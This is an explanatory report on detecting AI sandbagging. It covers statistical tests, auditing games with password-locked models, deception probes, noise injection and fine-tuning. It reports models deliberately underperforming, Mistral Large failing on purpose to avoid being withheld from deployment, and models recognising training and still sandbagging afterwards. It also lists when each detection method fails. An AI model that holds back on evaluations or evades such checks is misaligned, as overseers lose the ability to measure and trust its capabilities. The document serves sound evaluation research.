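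Whether sandbagging counts as selective also depends on which questions the evaluator analyses together. A model that does equally badly on every question about dangerous viruses might look like an ordinary weak model on a virus test. Its poor answers would stand out if the evaluator added general biology questions. But a model would show the same pattern without sandbagging if its developer had removed its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

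Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models told to underperform may be easier to catch than models that scheme, and they did not test models trained to evade detection.

### Scoring worse than guessing

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with people who fake memory loss or poor hearing, perhaps to win compensation or avoid punishment. One solution is a *symptom validity test*, which usually offers two answers to each question. Someone who doesn't know which is right has to guess, and will be right about half the time. A score well below half usually means the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

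With 100 questions, the probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is

P(X ≤ 35) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 35)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. Guessers average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so 35 is three standard deviations too low.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. The chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is about 0.1%.

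Scores below chance are strong evidence of faking, but they are uncommon because many fakers realise that too many wrong answers would expose them. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the test catches 40 to 60% of people asked to fake a problem and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of fakers mainly pick wrong answers. Nearly half mix right and wrong answers to look like guessers, so their totals are no more suspicious than a real guesser's.

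Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs in 73 students who used this mixing strategy to fake red-green colour blindness. Each student had to pick the green square in each of 100 pairs. In one version of the test, the students tended to switch between right and wrong answers too often, as people do when they try to look random. In another, the colours varied in strength, which would make no difference to someone who saw red and green alike. But for 28% of the students, mistakes depended significantly on the strength of the colours, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. These students had apparently acted on their own ideas about which pairs a colour-blind person would find easy.

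People who fake memory problems can also get the pattern of difficulty wrong. *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)* notes that they may do worse than dementia patients on the easy parts of a memory test but better on the hard parts, much like the model made to underperform in Gan and colleagues' experiment.

The test for worse-than-chance scores carries over to models, even when a test has more than two options or some letters are correct more often than others. If letter c is the correct answer to a share p_c of the questions, and a model that ignores the questions picks it a share q_c of the time, its expected score is

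Σ p_c · q_c.

This is an average of the p_c values, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. On Gan and colleagues' test, the smallest was 23.7%, or about 59 of the 250 questions. When asked for very low scores, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got only three right, so both must have worked out the answers and then avoided them.

A score below chance doesn't always mean deliberate underperformance. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* mentions technical and procedural errors as another possible cause. When testing a model, an incorrect answer key would be one such error. Trick questions can also produce scores below chance. Most people who say that a hole contains 27 cubic feet of dirt, when it contains none, aren't avoiding the right answer. A test for sandbagging should therefore leave out questions with a tempting wrong answer.

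A model can also avoid detection by scoring above the guessing level, as Claude did when its target was 60% or more. A score above that level does not show whether the model is holding back.

### A preference for certain letters

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the clinical method, which looks for below-chance scores, on three small models. Each model answered 2,000 ten-option questions, 500 in each of four subjects, with and without an instruction to underperform. Guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

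Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely did not follow the instruction to underperform. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring the middle of the list, choosing option E 32% of the time and F 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to underperform.

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when given a more specific task. Their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when Cacioli asked them to choose the least likely option. A vague request to do badly apparently didn't lead them to use this ability.

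To check whether the wrong answers at E and F were especially tempting, Cacioli ran a second study the same month with the options rotated, so that every answer moved to a different letter. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. Its overall accuracy when answering honestly was 38.0%.

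The result was less clear for individual questions. Llama gave the same letter before and after rotation only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. The content of the options still seems to have affected which questions got an E. Phi leaned towards J in the first study but not in the second, so the evidence for a preferred position comes only from Llama.

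Gan and colleagues found a stronger bias towards one answer letter in models they had trained to score low. At Qwen3.5-4B's lowest setting, 97% of its new errors were D, while two Llama models settled on A. None of the ordinary models they tested gave any letter more than 30% of the time. Even when the model trained to score low was only as inaccurate as Qwen3-1.7B, 46% of its answers were D, compared with 28% for the smaller model's most common letter.

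A model that favours one letter scores close to guessing level, so a test for below-chance scores misses it, but counting how often it picks each letter reveals the pattern. Counting doesn't work for questions without lettered options, and a more sophisticated model could spread its errors evenly across the letters. GPT-5.6 did this without being asked when Gan and colleagues had it play a beginner. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, which is still above guessing level, so neither test would have caught it.

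### The order of the scores

The timing of a model's good performance may also reveal that it is trying to stay below a limit. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, using simulated agents that were simple decision-making programs rather than language models. Each agent faced up to 50 tasks and earned between 0 and 90 points on each, with more points for more dangerous behaviour. The evaluators shut down any agent whose total reached a limit. The remaining agents could then behave as they liked for a further period.

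An agent trying to maximise its total points over both periods will hold back during the evaluation. When the limit was generous, it typically behaved dangerously for the first five to ten tasks and then switched mostly to safer actions. An incapable agent would score low from the start.

A *likelihood-ratio test* compares how probable the same scores are under two explanations:

Λ = P(scores | incapable) / P(scores | sandbagging).

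Suppose an agent's first three scores are 90, 70 and 90. In the simulation, an incapable agent earns each of these scores 1% of the time, so the sequence has a probability of one in a million. For a sandbagger that opens with its most dangerous action, the probability is 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.75, or 5.6%. The scores are about 56,000 times as probable from this sandbagger as from an incapable agent.

The test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points. It was almost useless with a limit of 100 and a further period of 100 tasks, because the sandbagger had to act like an incapable agent nearly all the time. The 100-point limit may be unrealistically strict, since an incapable agent averages 2.4 points a task, or 120 over 50 tasks, and would often exceed it too.

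The evaluators in this simulation also knew exactly how each kind of agent would behave, which nobody knows for a real model. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping a model unaware of how strict the limit is, since a model that expects a generous limit has less reason to underperform deliberately. They warn that a model that anticipates the test could sandbag in a way designed to defeat it.

### Making a weaker model's mistakes

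The tests look for different faults in the imitation, and each one has conditions that an evaluator may be unable to meet.

| How the model holds back | What can reveal it | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids correct answers | A score below guessing level | The model keeps its score higher |
| Makes errors regardless of difficulty | Person-fit | The difficulty of the questions is unknown |
| Favours certain letters | A count of the letters | The questions have no options to choose from |
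| Hides one kind of ability | Person-fit across several subjects | The model really lacks that ability |
| Acts like a weaker model on every question | Comparison with an earlier test | No honest earlier result exists |
| Starts well, then holds back near a limit | A likelihood-ratio test on the order of scores | The limit is strict, or the model's strategy is unknown |

If a model gave every possible set of answers exactly as often as a genuinely weaker one, the likelihood ratio between the two would always be 1, and no statistical test could tell them apart from one set of answers, however many questions it covered. The better a model simulates a weaker test-taker, the harder its sandbagging is to detect from its answers.

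Prompted models are mostly poor at such simulations, as the reading tests with simulated pupils showed, and this gives evaluators some protection for now. Training may remove that protection. Cacioli cites a 2025 auditing game in which models trained to sandbag copied the performance profiles of weaker models well enough to evade accuracy-based detection.

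## Does access to the model itself reveal that it is holding back?

The auditing game that Cacioli cites also tested what evaluators can learn by looking inside a model or training it further. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

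Two of the models sandbagged, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on cybersecurity puzzles. Each had a secret password that raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on some test, which proved that it had been holding back. The team trying to detect the sandbagging did not know the passwords.

The other three models were honest, and the rules discouraged accusing them. To win, the detecting team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for all the honest ones. It also had to support each accusation with evidence a referee could follow. The honest models could have harmless odd habits, but none could score more than five points below the model it was made from on any test in the game.

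In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It received no feedback on its performance between the phases.

| Model | What it was really doing | Suspicion, first phase | Suspicion, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
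| Oak | Sandbagging on cybersecurity puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but fond of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

Most of the team's verdicts were wrong. It classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). It would have got three right by calling every model honest. Its first report called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". The percentages probably overstate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded figures above 90% or below 50%.

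Many of the errors came from treating ordinary incompetence as suspicious. An AI system that read the transcripts considered Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test suspicious because it was almost exactly half. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its honest baseline, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

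In an easier practice game, the team had caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones. Models trained to copy a weaker model's outputs were harder to recognise than models instructed to do badly.

### Reading the activations

The team trained linear probes to detect deception. They told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. If sandbagging resembles lying internally, the probe's score should rise when a model sandbags.

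The probe gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. The team saw these scores but did not trust the probe enough to rely on it. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. Nobody could explain why, in tic-tac-toe, the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

The probes also raised false alarms. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, which triggered the probes. The team could see which words were responsible but could not remove their effect to check whether any sign of sandbagging remained. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

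Oak's probe did not work. When the team told Oak to do badly, the probe's score did not rise, so the team ignored that probe. Probes trained after the game on examples of sandbagging were no better overall. They detected Cedar on some tests but not on a set of reasoning puzzles, and they did not detect Oak.

Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide something. Two did badly on maths questions in English but answered normally in other languages. The researchers asked each model directly about its secret, so a detector had to recognise a false denial rather than a deliberately wrong answer. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

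The kind of probe used in the auditing game had a median score of 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, and 0.52 when they had been trained to deceive. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the tested models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only replies whose reasoning showed what the model believed.

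They also found a calibration error in the code behind an influential result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The corrected detection rate is 73.2%.

A probe for deception may also miss sandbagging because the model may not be lying. It could have learned to give wrong answers as a reflex, without representing them as false, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Taylor and colleagues have the same doubt about Cedar and Oak. Oak's probe may therefore have failed either because probes are unreliable or because Oak did not represent its wrong answers as false.

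### Adding noise to the weights

A cruder test is to damage the model slightly and check whether its score goes up. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add random numbers to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This should mostly hurt performance if the model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). If it is, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding the model back before doing much damage to its underlying ability.

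They try about 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, and calculate the *improvement ratio*

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. In the 17 comparisons where a prompt told the model to do badly, the ratio was always higher than for the same model trying its best. On grade-school science questions, for example, it was 10.3 for a sandbagging Phi-3-medium and 1.03 for an honest one. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen.

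The ratio can exaggerate the difference, because a model that starts low has more room to improve. A model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that scores 30% can reach 3.3. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the model started below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test. If noise made such a model guess at random, its score would more than double. It would be fairer to compare it with an honest model that starts equally low. The ratio also uses the best of roughly 500 scores, so some improvement is likely by luck. An honest Llama 3 8B reached 1.14 on maths problems, while the same model reached only 1.18 when sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge.

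Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, but it then read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two noisy versions got all 30. If every noisy version had a two-in-three chance on each problem, the probability that at least one of 500 would get them all right would be about 0.3%, so luck is a poor explanation.

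Mistral Large had also written down why it was failing, in remarks such as "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range", so anyone reading its reasoning would have caught the sandbagging without adding noise. The two versions that recovered fully did not mention the note's incentive, so the noise may have worked by making the model overlook the note. A model whose sandbagging doesn't depend on a passage in its prompt might react differently to noise.

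Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after their game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied so much from test to test that a test with sandbagging would have a higher ratio than one without it only about two times in three. Models that had merely been told to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2. The method also requires running the whole test many times, which takes a lot of compute when each task has many steps.

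### Training on one correct example

In the second phase, the team took a problem that a model had struggled with, had Claude solve it, and trained the model repeatedly on that one solution. They used a single example because they hoped it would release a hidden ability without teaching an honest model much.

Training on a single example restored every sandbagging model's full performance on the test the example came from. After this training, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password, and the team's suspicion of it rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to train any model on the cybersecurity puzzles. The researchers found afterwards, too late to count, that one example raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 35 points.

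Training on examples from a different test was less reliable. Training on one science solution raised Cedar's score on the cybersecurity puzzles by 17 points. But training Oak on examples from tests where it was performing normally did not raise its score on the puzzles where it was sandbagging, which is why the team wrongly cleared it of sandbagging. An evaluator who trains a sandbagging model on the wrong subject could therefore come to trust it more.

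Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to accuse it of holding back. The small reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which would make any improvement look a little larger than it was.

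### Why removing it is easier than proving it

Suppose a model deliberately holds back h points on a test. It may lose another u points for innocent reasons, such as misunderstanding the answer format, and the training example may teach it something new worth ℓ points. If the training removes both shortfalls, the score rises by

gain = h + u + ℓ.

An evaluator who wants to remove sandbagging only needs the model to reach its true ability. The sizes of the three terms don't matter, and a little extra learning is a fairly harmless error when the question is how dangerous a model could be. Proving sandbagging is harder, because the evaluator has to show that h is above zero and the test measures only the total. Baobab's 10 points included no sandbagging, and Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the other 22 of its 35 points must have come from something else. The recovered chess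 moves are similarly ambiguous, because retraining Maia-2's final layer could add information as well as release what was already there.

The game may have made sandbagging harder to detect than necessary. In a commentary on the paper, Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, point out that a password-protected model has the same structure as an honest model that nobody has yet prompted well, because both would do better in some circumstance. They could have trained the honest models to their full ability before the game, so that any large gain would have indicated sandbagging, but an evaluator can't arrange that for a real model.

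Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers train models on correct examples before dangerous-capability tests, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Proof of sandbagging would still be valuable because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes, a model that deliberately hides an ability may be deceptive in other ways. The Institute also points out that training and probes need more access than developers often give outside evaluators. Those evaluators may have only the model's answers and statistics such as person-fit to go on.

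### When nobody can write the correct example

Correct examples are easy to find for school maths problems, but not for open-ended research or tasks beyond any human expert. Ryd and colleagues (2026), from the research programme MATS, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether a weaker supervisor's answers could be used instead. Their sandbagging model gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. The researchers then measured how much of the model's true performance they could restore through training in olympiad maths, science and programming.

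| Training | Performance restored |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85 to 94% |
| Imitating answers from Llama 3.1 8B, maths only | 40% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83 to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none in most runs |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88 to 99% |

The last row includes runs with the very weak Llama supervisor. Reinforcement learning alone usually failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that its supervisor accepted, as some of the models trained on human approval did. Training the model to imitate answers first, even poor ones, got it to attempt the problems properly, so reinforcement learning then had some correct answers to reward.

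These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When it could, the share restored with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but could still sandbag afterwards, so a good score at the end of training does not guarantee that the model will perform well later.

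### Models with their own reasons to hold back

The auditing game used ten artificial models, five of them in the practice game, and only one detecting team. Both sandbagging models in the final game were built from Llama 3.3 70B. This sample is too small to estimate how often any method would succeed. The result for training on one example is consistent with earlier work on password-protected models, but those models have the same artificial design.

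None of these studies shows how a model that sandbags for its own reasons would respond. Mistral Large comes closest, but the researchers planted its motive in a file. Such a model might be easier to catch because, unlike Cedar and Oak, it would probably have to work out when and how to hold back, and it might do so in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did. It might also be harder to correct, because it could recognise an attempt to train the sandbagging away and cooperate only until the training ended.

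Developers mostly report checks of what models write and do. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's description of a "lightweight" check in which a model graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had monitored Claude Opus 5 during use inside the company and found no sandbagging. Such checks would probably catch a model that explains itself as openly as Mistral Large did. They provide much weaker evidence about a model like Cedar, because a team found nothing in Cedar's transcripts in 160 person-hours.

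Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. A model that notices a test may simply behave better, so this is not evidence of sandbagging. Recognising a test is also different from recognising training. But models are getting better at recognising tests, and Ryd and colleagues' method works well only if a model can't recognise training.
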